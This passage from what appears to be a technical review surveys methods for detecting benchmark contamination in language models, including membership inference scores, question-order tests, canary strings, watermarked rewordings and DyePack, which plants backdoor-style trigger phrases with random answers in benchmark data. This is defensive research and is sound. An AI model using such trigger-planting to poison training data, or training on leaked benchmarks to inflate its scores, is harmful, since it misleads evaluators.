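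Small changes to a text can also make it harder to detect. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones and tested two related methods, perplexity and a comparison with another model. At thresholds that flagged 10% of unseen texts, the methods flagged only 2% to 8% of the altered training texts. A model trained on a lightly reworded benchmark could therefore pass a contamination test that uses the original wording.

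Newer detectors have not clearly solved these problems. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62 for Min-K% Prob and 0.56 to 0.60 for Min-K%++ on texts of different lengths, across five models with up to 20 billion parameters. Both methods did worse on paraphrased text. *Gap-K%* (2026), which compares each token with the model's top prediction, still reports results on WikiMIA, along with the harder Pile data from Duan and colleagues.

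The methods can work when exposure is recent and strong. Shi and colleagues continued training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 27 million tokens of text, into which they had inserted 200 items from each of four benchmarks. They left out another 200 items from each benchmark for comparison, so age was not a confounder. Min-K% Prob had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.98, although perplexity did nearly as well. With a learning rate one-tenth as high, so that each training step changed the model less, the AUCs for these benchmarks fell to between 0.56 and 0.76.

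Fu, Uzuner and colleagues also found that fine-tuning data is easier to detect than pretraining data. A method's success on a freshly fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that it will detect a question that appeared once in pretraining.

### Why short items are harder, and how pooling helps

Benchmark questions are often short, so they give a detector little evidence. With K at 20, Min-K% Prob uses 10 tokens from a 50-token question and 100 tokens from a 500-token passage. If the tokens were independent, averaging ten times as many would cut the score's random variation by a factor of about three. One unusual name can therefore change a short question's score far more than a passage's score.

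Shi and colleagues found that AUCs rose with text length on WikiMIA, and the DC-PDD paper reported the same for Chinese patents. In both tests, members and non-members came from different periods, and longer texts also contain more clues to their age. But in the 2026 results, Min-K% Prob did best on the shortest texts. Length probably helps when there is a real trace of exposure to measure, but these tests do not establish how much.

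Pooling many items can reveal a difference that is too small to classify any one of them. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.53, and its scores for members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. The average scores of the two groups then differ by about 0.11 standard deviations. With 100 items in each group, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 23% of the time. With 1,000 items in each group, the probability falls to about 0.9%.

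Maini and colleagues use this principle in a method called dataset inference, which asks whether a model trained on a dataset as a whole. It has four steps:

1. The tester collects items from the suspect dataset and comparable items that the model cannot have seen, then divides each group into two parts.
2. The tester uses the model to calculate 52 scores for every item, including perplexity and Min-K% Prob.
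3. On the first parts, a linear regression learns which combination of scores best separates suspect items from clean ones.
4. The tester applies that combination to the second parts and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect items look more like training data on average.

The regression is useful because no single detector works on every kind of text. For example, comparing a text with versions that had synonyms substituted worked well on philosophy papers but had an AUC below 0.5 on medical abstracts. Testing the regression on separate items keeps chance patterns in the data it was fitted to from inflating its results.

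Given 1,000 examples each of training and validation data, the method distinguished the two in all 20 parts of the Pile for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, with p-values below 0.1. For more than half of the parts, about 100 examples were enough. As a negative control, the researchers compared pairs of groups taken from the validation data, and no p-value fell below 0.1. That threshold is less strict than the usual 0.05, but many of the p-values for training data were far smaller.

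The main obstacle is obtaining a matched clean set, which must come from the same source as the suspect data and must have stayed private. Maini and colleagues give the example of an author who has unpublished drafts of a book. A benchmark's creators could meet the requirement by writing 2,000 questions, publishing a random 1,000 and keeping the rest private. Outsiders usually have no such set, and questions they write later can differ in style or subject.

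Pooling makes those differences more likely to cause a false positive. If style alone gave the detector an AUC of 0.53, the test with 1,000 items in each group would typically give a p-value of about 0.009 for a model that had seen none of them. An auditor can first check whether a word-count classifier separates the two groups, which would show that they do not match. Subtler differences may remain even if it cannot, so a model known to be clean is also a useful control.

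Dataset inference as Maini and colleagues designed it needs the model's probabilities for supplied text. Two later methods are meant to work without them. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only black-box access, but does not cover cases where a developer trained on less than half of the dataset. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect dataset and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The changes are larger if the dataset was in the original training data. This method needs no log-probabilities, but the auditor must be able to fine-tune the model, for example through a commercial service.

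### Detection after reinforcement learning

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. For mathematics, a program can reward any attempt whose final answer is correct. If benchmark questions are among the practice problems, the model can learn to solve them without training on the official solutions.

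Reinforcement learning weakens the basis of the methods above, which is that training on a text raises its probability. Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning raise it directly, but reinforcement learning raises the probability of the model's own answers that earn a reward, so the wording of the question and of the official solution need not become more likely.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, looked for evidence in how the model answers. They measured the entropy of each next-token prediction, which is high when the model is undecided and low when it is nearly certain:

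$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Entropy is 0.69 nats when two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.10 nats when one has 98% and the other 2%. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy as a model settles on solutions that earn rewards. But entropy also falls on questions that were not in the training data, so low entropy alone is not good evidence of contamination.

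Their detector, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can leave its usual line of reasoning:

1. The tester asks the question, has the model answer with its most likely tokens, and records the entropy at each token.
2. The tester sends the question again with the first answer attached, asks for a different solution, and records the entropy in the same way.
3. A program measures how similar the two entropy sequences are. High similarity suggests that the model has learned to follow one path for that question.

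The score is the cosine similarity of the two sequences multiplied by the ratio of the shorter answer's length to the longer one's. Cosine similarity is a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers match in pattern. If it is 0.9 and the answers have 160 and 200 tokens, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

To test the method, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning. The training data included half of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and some of the puzzles from two logic datasets. The researchers then tried to tell the included items from those left out. The table shows the average AUC over the four datasets.

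| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| CDD | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The researchers applied the probability-based methods to the models' answers because they did not expect reinforcement learning to change the probability of the questions. CDD also failed, perhaps because reinforcement learning makes answers more uniform even for questions outside the training data.

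Self-Critique did better, but an AUC of 0.70 is too low to identify individual leaked questions reliably. The estimates for AIME are also imprecise, because each edition has only 30 problems, 15 of which were in the training data. The AUC for Qwen was 0.72 on both editions, each with a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.90.

Unlike Min-K% Prob, Self-Critique needs probabilities only for text that the model generates. Probabilities for the three most likely tokens at each position are enough, since using three instead of 50 lowered the AUC on the 2025 AIME problems only from 0.716 to 0.702. An interface that cannot score supplied text may therefore still support this test.

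Exposure during pretraining can make it harder to detect contamination from reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on half of the GSM8K test set, but GSM8K had probably leaked into the model's pretraining data too. Self-Critique worked better on the questions with weaker signs of pretraining exposure. An auditor may therefore find it hard to tell which stage of training included the questions from a widely copied benchmark.

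## Tests with a known false-alarm rate: question order and planted markers

Methods such as Min-K% Prob compare benchmark questions with other texts, so any difference between the two groups can cause a false alarm. A tester can avoid this by comparing a benchmark with versions of itself that differ only by a random choice. A model that never saw the benchmark would assign a higher probability to the published version only by chance, and the tester can calculate how often that will happen.

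### Testing for the published order

Oren and colleagues apply this idea to the order of the questions. Most benchmarks are files that list questions in a particular order. A dataset is called exchangeable if any other order would have been equally likely. A model trained on the file may have learned the published order, and will then assign it a higher probability than a shuffled one.

In the simplest version of the test, the tester joins the questions into one long text, gets its log-probability from the model, and does the same for m shuffled copies. The p-value is:

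$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles more likely than the published order}}{m + 1}$$

If the tester tries 99 shuffles and the model gives none of them a higher probability than the published order, p is 1/100, or 0.01, because with a clean model each of the 100 orders has the same chance of ranking first. If four of the shuffles had a higher probability, p would be 0.05.

Reaching a very low p-value this way takes a lot of computation. The model has to process the whole benchmark for every shuffle, and with m shuffles p cannot fall below 1/(m + 1), so a p-value of one in a million would take at least 999,999 shuffles. The model also has to assign the published order a higher probability than nearly all the shuffles, even though some orders may get a higher probability for unrelated reasons, such as duplicate questions ending up side by side.

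Oren and colleagues therefore designed a second version:

1. The tester divides the file into shards, which are blocks of consecutive questions.
2. Within each shard, the tester shuffles the questions several dozen times and averages the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
3. The tester subtracts this average from the log-probability of the shard in its published order.
4. A t-test checks whether the differences are above zero on average.

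Suppose there are 50 shards, and the differences average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The t-statistic is 0.5 / (1.5/√50) = 2.36, which gives a p-value of about 0.011. If the average were 1.5 with the same spread and the same number of shuffles, the p-value would be about three in a billion. The p-value depends on how consistently, across shards, the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones. The simple test would need more than 300 million shuffles to reach a p-value that low.

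In exchange, the sharded test gives a weaker guarantee. Its false-positive rate is approximate, and the proof assumes that the questions are independent of each other. The simple test's rate is exact for any exchangeable dataset.

### How many copies the test can detect

To find out how much exposure the test needs, Oren and colleagues inserted ten test sets of 500 to 1,533 questions into Wikipedia text and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on the resulting 20.2 billion tokens. The table gives the p-values from the sharded test.

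| Copies of each test set | Test sets | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.16, 0.48, 0.46 |
| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹, 3 × 10⁻¹³, about 0 |
| 50 | PIQA, two subjects from MMLU | about 0 |
| 100 | Another subject from MMLU | about 0 |

The simple test also detected all seven sets with ten or more copies, but with 100 shuffles it could not give a p-value below about 0.01. Neither version detected a set that appeared only once. In another experiment with one, two, four and seven copies, the sharded test detected some sets at two copies, and the researchers put the detection threshold at around four copies.

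This threshold may not apply to a commercial model. Larger models memorize more, which should make detection easier, but they also train on far more text, so each copy makes up a smaller share of it. Ai2's Dolma 3 dataset, for example, is about 300 times as large as the training set in this experiment.

### An audit of five public models

Oren and colleagues then applied the sharded test to LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B, GPT-2 XL and BioMedLM, using eight public benchmarks. BioMedLM was a negative control because its developers trained it only on biomedical literature. Its lowest p-value was 0.236, so the order of examples in the benchmark files did not seem to cause false alarms.

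Apart from MMLU, the only significant result was for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. But the researchers tested four models on seven benchmarks, and 28 independent tests on clean models would have about a 3% chance of producing at least one p-value that low. They had also run other tests while developing the method, which makes it difficult to correct fully for multiple testing. They consider the result borderline and do not claim to have proved contamination.

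A stronger model might also detect a pattern in the question order that BioMedLM does not. The control therefore makes a false alarm for Mistral less likely but cannot rule it out.

The test can raise false alarms when the order of a file carries information, as MMLU shows. It flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 test files for BioMedLM or GPT-2, neither of which could have seen the benchmark. The researchers suspected that these files were not exchangeable and left them out. On the remaining 43, the combined p-values were 0.014 for LLaMA2 and 0.011 for Mistral. Because the researchers had selected the files using the test's own results, they treated these p-values as suggestive, without a guaranteed false-positive rate.

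### What the order test misses

The test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the benchmark's questions in their published order than in other orders. A model that learned every answer may show no such difference if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the model saw them one at a time on different web pages. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) adds that large parts of the file must fall within the text the model processes at once during training, because otherwise the model has little chance to learn which question follows which.

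A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. Oren and colleagues argue that most of the test sets are unlikely to appear more than two to ten times in the audited models' training data, but this holds only for copies that keep the published order.

An outsider also rarely knows whether a benchmark's creators grouped the questions by topic, sorted them by difficulty or numbered them. Oren and colleagues recommend that creators shuffle the questions before release and say publicly that they did. Even then, the test needs gray-box access that can score supplied text, which many commercial interfaces do not offer.

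### Why most detectors cannot bound their false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, consider how an accuser could convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained a model on particular data. The accuser has to show that a model trained without the data would rarely produce the same result. The direct way to show this is to retrain the model many times without the data and count the false alarms. An outsider cannot do this with a commercial model, because the training data and procedure are secret and retraining would cost too much.

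Researchers have tried three substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues object to all of them:

- **Comparing with later texts.** Texts written after the training cutoff differ in date and subject. They also show only how the model treats other texts, not how a clean model would treat the one in question. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain text would still predict it well, while none would predict the comparison texts well. The comparison would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate would be 50%.
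- **Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff.** These are more alike, but few texts qualify. The developer may also have copied a source months before the official cutoff, in which case neither group was in the training data, or may have added newer data later.
- **Comparing with unpublished versions.** An author could compare a published text with earlier drafts, as Maini and colleagues suggested for dataset inference. But the final version usually differs from the drafts in quality, and publishing a text changes what other people write.

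Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last point by imagining that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include Wikipedia articles and reviews that mention him. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had trained the model on the books.

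This objection probably matters less for benchmarks than for copyright. Training on a forum post that quotes a test question is also contamination. A false alarm would require the model to have trained on text that makes the question more predictable without repeating it, and people write little about most benchmark questions.

Despite the objections, a high score from another detector can still be a reason to investigate. But the false-positive rate that a tester measures on comparison texts may be wrong by an unknown amount.

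### Designs that can

The problem disappears if the data's creator makes a random choice before publication. Suppose the creator draws one code at random from N possible codes and prints it in the file. The tester later ranks all N codes by how likely the model finds them. If the tester flags the model whenever the published code is among the top k, then:

$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

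If the model ranks the published code first among 1,000 possible codes, the p-value is 0.001; if it ranks the code tenth, the p-value is 0.01. A clean model may assign much higher probability to some codes than to others, but those probabilities cannot depend on which code was drawn. This holds only if the draw was random and the code did not influence anything else in the training data. A meaningless code that only a web crawler is likely to read should meet the second condition.

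The same logic applies to the question-order test if the benchmark's creators shuffled the file before release, because the published order is then a random draw. The simple test ranks that order among other possible orders. If nobody knows how the creators ordered the file, the test depends on the assumption that the order was random. A negative control such as BioMedLM supports that assumption but does not prove that the false-positive rate is low for other models.

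Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a watermark, a statistical pattern set by a random secret key. The other is verbatim extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model produce a long, unpredictable passage from the data. If the passage is one of a million equally plausible continuations and the tester tries ten prompts, the chance of a false match is about ten in a million. Nobody can count the plausible continuations, so this bound is approximate. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django fix from little more than a task ID, which is evidence of this second kind, although correct code has fewer plausible continuations than ordinary prose.

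### Canary strings

The simplest marker is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that benchmark creators put in their files. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post about how developers filter training data, the practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. The string was meant to help developers find and remove pages containing the benchmark before training.

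A tester with only black-box access can also ask the model for the planted string, with web search turned off. A false alarm is practically impossible, because a model that has never seen a string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of guessing it. With gray-box access to the model's scores for supplied text, a tester could also rank the real string among random alternatives, which might reveal exposure too weak for the model to reproduce it.

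GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced the BIG-bench string, and so did Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 more recently. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from November 2025, takes Gemini 3 Pro's reproduction of the string as a sign that Google probably trained Gemini 3 on a broad set of benchmark data.

Recalling the string proves only that the model saw at least one document containing it. As *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* points out, that document may have been a post about benchmarks rather than a benchmark file. Many later benchmarks also included the BIG-bench string in their own files, so recalling it does not show which benchmark leaked.

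Google filters its training data by searching for the benchmark questions themselves, not for canary strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* objects that this misses any benchmark Google did not think to look for. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method is stronger because it also catches questions on pages without the string, but would prefer to use both. If Google's filter works well, Gemini could reproduce the string without having been trained on the questions. Because people often copy questions without the string, a model can also be trained on the questions and fail to reproduce it, so that failure is weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated.

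### DyePack: planted answers

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, plant a marker in the questions and answers. The method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with training data so that a particular phrase triggers a particular response. It has four steps:

1. The creators choose several trigger phrases, such as "Find the hidden gem!", and draw one answer option at random for each phrase.
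2. They add each phrase to a group of multiple-choice questions and list the drawn option as the official answer, whether or not it is correct.
3. They mix these planted questions into the benchmark and publish the file.
4. To test a model, they ask it the planted questions and find its most common answer for each phrase. If that answer is the drawn option, the phrase counts as a hit.

A clean model may have odd habits, such as choosing A whenever it is unsure. But because the creators drew the options at random, any habit matches the drawn option with probability 1/K, where K is the number of options. With B phrases, the chance of at least τ hits is:

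$$P(\text{hits} \ge \tau) = \sum_{i=\tau}^{B}\binom{B}{i}\left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{B-i}$$

Suppose there are ten options and two phrases. A clean model has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of scoring two hits and a 19% chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) of scoring at least one, so two hits are fairly strong evidence of contamination and one hit is weak evidence. With eight phrases, a clean model's chance of scoring seven or more hits is about 7 in 10 million.

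Cheng and colleagues tested this on five open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced a tenth of the questions in each dataset with planted ones and fine-tuned the models on the modified datasets for one pass. On part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, four of the contaminated models scored eight hits out of eight and the fifth scored seven. No clean model scored more than one. But with a single phrase, two of the five clean models scored a hit, so several phrases are essential.

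The method also worked on Alpaca, a dataset of open-ended requests, where the planted answers began with fixed sentences instead of naming an option. Results were weaker for one model, Llama-2-7B, which scored four hits out of eight. A clean model would do that about 0.5% of the time. (The paper gives 5.02%, which seems to be a misplaced decimal point.)

DyePack needs only black-box access, so it can run on any commercial model, but it is uncertain how often it would detect contamination there. Cheng and colleagues tested it on models fine-tuned on data that consisted almost entirely of the benchmark. When they mixed 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 from another benchmark, the contaminated models still scored five to eight hits out of eight, but the whole mixture had only 1.6 million tokens. The team lacked the computing power to test the method at the scale of pretraining.

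The test can also miss a model that saw the questions without their answers, because it could not have learned the planted responses. The experiments required immediate answers, whereas a model that reasons through each question might choose the correct option despite the trigger. A developer could also find and remove the planted questions. These problems make the test miss contaminated models, but they do not raise its false-positive rate.

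### Watermarked rewordings

Planted answers make part of a benchmark unusable for scoring. Watermarking can instead mark every question while keeping its meaning. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues have a language model reword the questions using a secret key. Before each new token, the key and the two preceding tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the program makes those tokens more likely. About 50% of the tokens in ordinary text are green, compared with 73% in one strongly watermarked question.

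A model trained on the reworded questions develops a slight preference for the same green tokens. To measure this preference, the tester feeds the questions to the model and calculates how often its most likely token at each position is green. For a clean model, 50% of these predictions should be green, because they do not depend on the key.

Even a tiny preference can be detectable. In one test, 53% of a contaminated model's predictions were green across about 47,000 positions. Chance would give around 23,500 green tokens with a standard deviation of 108, so the excess of roughly 1,400 is 13 standard deviations. The p-value was about 10⁻³⁹.

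Sander and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, inserting different numbers of copies of three watermarked benchmarks. Each table cell gives the p-value, then the increase in the model's score in percentage points.

| Copies | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 questions from MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (+5.1) |
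| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (+9.5) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The test gave its lowest p-values when contamination had inflated the score most, which is useful for an auditor. Contamination was easier to detect with larger benchmarks because they contain more tokens to count. Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper limit on the probability that the model is clean.

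The researchers describe the test as white-box, but gray-box access is enough if the interface returns the model's top prediction at each position of a supplied text. The test works best when the suspect model and the rewording model divide text into the same tokens, since otherwise the tester can score only the tokens that both vocabularies share. Rewording can also damage questions, as when the smaller of two rewording models left out information needed to answer a physics problem. Still, the Llama models that the researchers tested kept about the same scores and the same ranking overall.

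### STAMP: comparing public and private versions

Rastogi and colleagues use watermarks differently in their method, STAMP. A language model rewords every question several times, each time with a different watermark key. The benchmark's creators publish one version and keep the others private. To test a model, they subtract the average perplexity of each question's private versions from the perplexity of its public version, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is below zero. If it is, the public wording is more predictable to the model than equivalent wordings it cannot have seen.

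The same program writes all the versions, which avoids a common source of false alarms. Language models tend to assign higher probability to text written by language models, so comparing human-written questions with machine rewordings can give misleading results. A word-count classifier separated the original questions from rewordings with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.84 on four benchmarks, but it separated public from private rewordings with AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.57.

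STAMP tests its method on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model further trained on 6.7 billion tokens, including one copy of 1,000 reworded questions from each of the four benchmarks. The table compares STAMP's p-values with those from dataset inference, which used other, unseen questions from the same benchmark as a reference.

| Benchmark | STAMP | STAMP without watermarks | Dataset inference |
|---|---|---|---|
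| TriviaQA | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | 0.000007 | 0.001 | 0.71 |

STAMP detected all four benchmarks when the training data contained only one copy of each. The question-order test could not detect a single copy in its own experiment. Detectors that judge each question separately, including Min-K% Prob, did little better than guessing. STAMP is more sensitive because it compares each question with rewordings of the same question, so differences in difficulty or subject cancel out. The watermarks also help, perhaps because they make the wording slightly less predictable, and models memorize unusual text more readily.

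The guarantee would be strongest if the creators chose the public version of each question separately at random. In the experiment, the researchers made one random choice for each benchmark, so a key that happened to produce more natural wording could have favored the public version throughout. To check for this, they used the same public keys to reword questions that the contaminated model had not seen. The test produced no false alarms on these questions, with p-values from 0.15 to 0.56 across the four benchmarks. It also produced none on five ordinary models that had never seen the rewordings.

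STAMP also detected contamination when only 40% of a benchmark's questions had leaked. With four copies in the training data and a weaker watermark than in the table for Sander and colleagues' method, STAMP's p-values were close to zero on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, while Sander and colleagues' test gave 0.61 and 0.13, respectively.

These experiments added the benchmarks late in training, when exposure is easier to detect, and the signal weakened as the amount of other text grew. The decline slowed beyond 4 billion tokens, but a commercial model may train on trillions. STAMP also needs gray-box access to score supplied text. Only someone with the private versions can run it, so an outside auditor would need the creators' help. Publishing the private versions would let them enter training data too.

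### Benchmarks that are already public

DyePack, watermarking and STAMP cannot test whether a model trained on the original MMLU or GSM8K, because neither benchmark contains their markers. Releasing a marked version now would not change the copies already on the web or in developers' datasets. A model trained on one of those copies would still pass the test, because it would show no trace of the new marker.

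Choosing a marker after a benchmark is published does not work either. If an auditor generated rewordings of GSM8K today to compare with the original, the original would not be a random pick from that group, because people wrote it and a machine wrote the rewordings. A model could prefer one or the other for that reason, without having seen the benchmark.

Question order is the exception, because every published file already has one. If the creators happened to shuffle the questions, an auditor can run the test years later without their help, as long as the developer trained on the file in that order and the interface can score supplied text.

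## Measuring how context changes predictions: a gray-box signal obtained from text alone

For a public benchmark without planted markers, a tester can compare a model's predictions with and without extra context, instead of comparing the benchmark with other texts. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model predicts an item from a dataset, first on its own and then after another item from the same dataset. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item provides information about its style, format and vocabulary, so the predictions usually improve. If the model trained on the dataset, the extra item adds little and may disrupt recall of the memorized wording, so the predictions often get worse.

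### CoDeC: how often context hurts

The method is called CoDeC, for Contamination Detection via Context. It has four steps:

1. The tester gets the model's average log-probability per token for an item on its own.
2. The tester puts a randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front and gets the average for the original item again.
3. The tester subtracts the first average from the second. A negative difference, Δ, means that the context made the item harder to predict.
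4. The tester repeats this for every item. The score is the share of items with a negative difference.

$$S_{\text{CoDeC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left[\Delta(x_i) < 0\right]$$

Both averages leave out the item's first ten tokens, where the switch from one text to another affects the predictions. If an item averages −2.1 on its own and −1.9 with context, Δ is +0.2 and the item does not count toward the score. If context lowers the average for 85 of 100 items, the score is 85%.

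A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had not trained on GSM8K, and it predicted a GSM8K problem about class sizes better when a problem about ticket prices came first. The same model had trained on scientific papers from arXiv, and it predicted an abstract about trapping cold atoms worse after an abstract about a trapped ion, even though the two are closely related.

Zawalski and colleagues tested the method on 13 models with known training data, using datasets that were in that data and others published later. The method's AUC was 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. This AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. The researchers also fine-tuned four models on various datasets, and the method's scores for those datasets rose above 90%.

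They treat a score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, a score below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as ambiguous. They also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. This is because context helps less when a dataset's items have little in common, which can raise an unseen dataset's score to as much as 60%.

CoDeC seems to measure familiarity with a source more than memory of individual texts, so a high score does not show that the model saw the particular items tested. A Pythia model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also had high scores on MMLU questions left out of the fine-tuning. For the open-data model OLMo 7B, scores came close to their final values after about 2% of training, when the model had probably not yet reached most of the passages tested.

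The method can still sometimes distinguish closely related datasets. A small Qwen2.5 model scored 100% on GSM8K's training questions and 27% on its test questions. Qwen's developers had deliberately trained on the training questions and removed training items that overlapped heavily with the test questions.

A low score is weak evidence that a large model is uncontaminated. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored only 45% on the same GSM8K training questions, which is no evidence of contamination under the 60% rule. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on memorization. If so, the score may reflect how a model reaches its answers, but it is a poor test of whether the model was trained on the questions.

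Training for chat can cause the opposite error. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because it kept predicting that the text would end and reasoning or a conversation would begin. Its confidence fell even when the context was an exact copy of the text being tested.

### Replacing probabilities with right or wrong

CoDeC needs gray-box access that can score supplied text. Lau and colleagues obtain a rougher version of the same signal from text alone. They give the model a text up to a chosen position and check whether the next token it writes is the correct one. They then repeat the query with passages from the same dataset in front. For each position j, they record the change:

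$$\delta_j = \mathbb{I}[\text{correct with context}] - \mathbb{I}[\text{correct without context}]$$

The value is +1 if context turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if nothing changed. The contamination score is the share of changes in which context hurt:

$$S = \frac{\text{number of positions hurt}}{\text{number hurt} + \text{number helped}}$$

Suppose the text is the earlier question about Mirela's lemons, and the context is another question from the same benchmark: "Tomas packs 5 boxes with 12 pears each and sells 8 pears. How many pears are left?" The table gives a pair of invented predictions for each of the ten words after "Mirela", the first without the context and the second with it.

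| Correct word | Model that has not seen the question | Change | Model that has seen it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| packs | is → packs | +1 | has → packs | +1 |
| 7 | her → 5 | 0 | 7 → 5 | −1 |
| crates | bags → boxes | 0 | crates → crates | 0 |
| with | of → with | +1 | with → with | 0 |
| 18 | 10 → 12 | 0 | 20 → 12 | 0 |
| lemons | apples → pears | 0 | lemons → lemons | 0 |
| each | each → each | 0 | each → each | 0 |
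| and | and → and | 0 | and → and | 0 |
| gives | sells → sells | 0 | gives → sells | −1 |
| away | away → away | 0 | away → away | 0 |

Context helped the unexposed model twice and never hurt it, so its score is 0. Context helped the exposed model once and hurt it twice, so its score is 2/3, or about 0.67. The tester always supplies the true text up to each position, so one wrong prediction does not affect the next.

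Two real patents show a similar contrast. On one from the training data of a small Pythia model, context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, for a score of 0.85. On one from 2025, it helped at 10 and hurt at 1, for a score of 0.09.

### Choosing positions and counting queries

In real text, context changes whether the prediction is correct at only about a tenth of positions. Many tokens are easy to predict without the context, like "away" in the example, and others are hard to predict even with it, like "18". A tester who picks positions at random would therefore need to check about 1,000 to find 100 changes.

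Nobody can know in advance where predictions will change, so Lau and colleagues look for runs of at least two tokens that appear in both the text and the context, and test the positions where the longest runs end. They skip the first ten tokens of the text. In one experiment, predictions changed at 14% of the chosen positions in texts the model had seen and 25% in unseen texts. At random positions, the figures were 12% and 15%. Overall, the method needed about a third as many queries as random selection to separate seen from unseen data equally well.

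The choice of context matters too. The researchers rank the dataset's other texts by how much vocabulary they share with the text being tested, then take 100 tokens from each of the top three. When they used random passages instead, the AUC for single texts fell from 0.82 to 0.72 on two small models. The number of passages made little difference.

The standard audit uses 100 texts, up to 16 positions in each, and two queries per position:

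$$100 \times 16 \times 2 = 3{,}200 \text{ queries}$$

Testing every position in 100 texts of 200 tokens would take 40,000 queries. An outsider can easily afford the audits, which cost about $74 for 12 datasets on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly $6 per dataset, and about 26 cents per dataset on DeepSeek-V3.

The shortcut may work better on long passages than on short benchmark questions. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the lemon question shares only four eligible positions with the pear question: "How", "many", "left" and the final question mark. Most models would probably predict these correctly with or without context, so the lemon question would add almost no information to the test.

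### Results on open models

Lau and colleagues tested their method on 11 base models (models without chat training) that had 125 million to 14 billion parameters and known training data. The table compares how well their method and others separated training datasets from unseen ones.

| Method | Access | AUC | Training datasets found at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | Gray-box | 0.961 | 70% |
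| Lau and colleagues' method | Black-box | 0.952 | 89% |
| zlib | Gray-box | 0.759 | 15% |
| Verbatim continuation | Black-box | 0.732 | 35% |
| SimMIA | Black-box | 0.674 | 6% |
| Min-K% Prob | Gray-box | 0.599 | 13% |
| SaMIA | Black-box | 0.562 | 32% |

The zlib method adjusts a text's log-likelihood for how much a standard program can compress it, since repetitive text is easy to predict. Verbatim continuation gives the model 50 tokens and counts how many of the next 50 it reproduces before its first mistake.

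When pooling results across texts, the text-only method did nearly as well as CoDeC, even though it discards the size of each change in probability. It did worse on single texts, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.86 for CoDeC.

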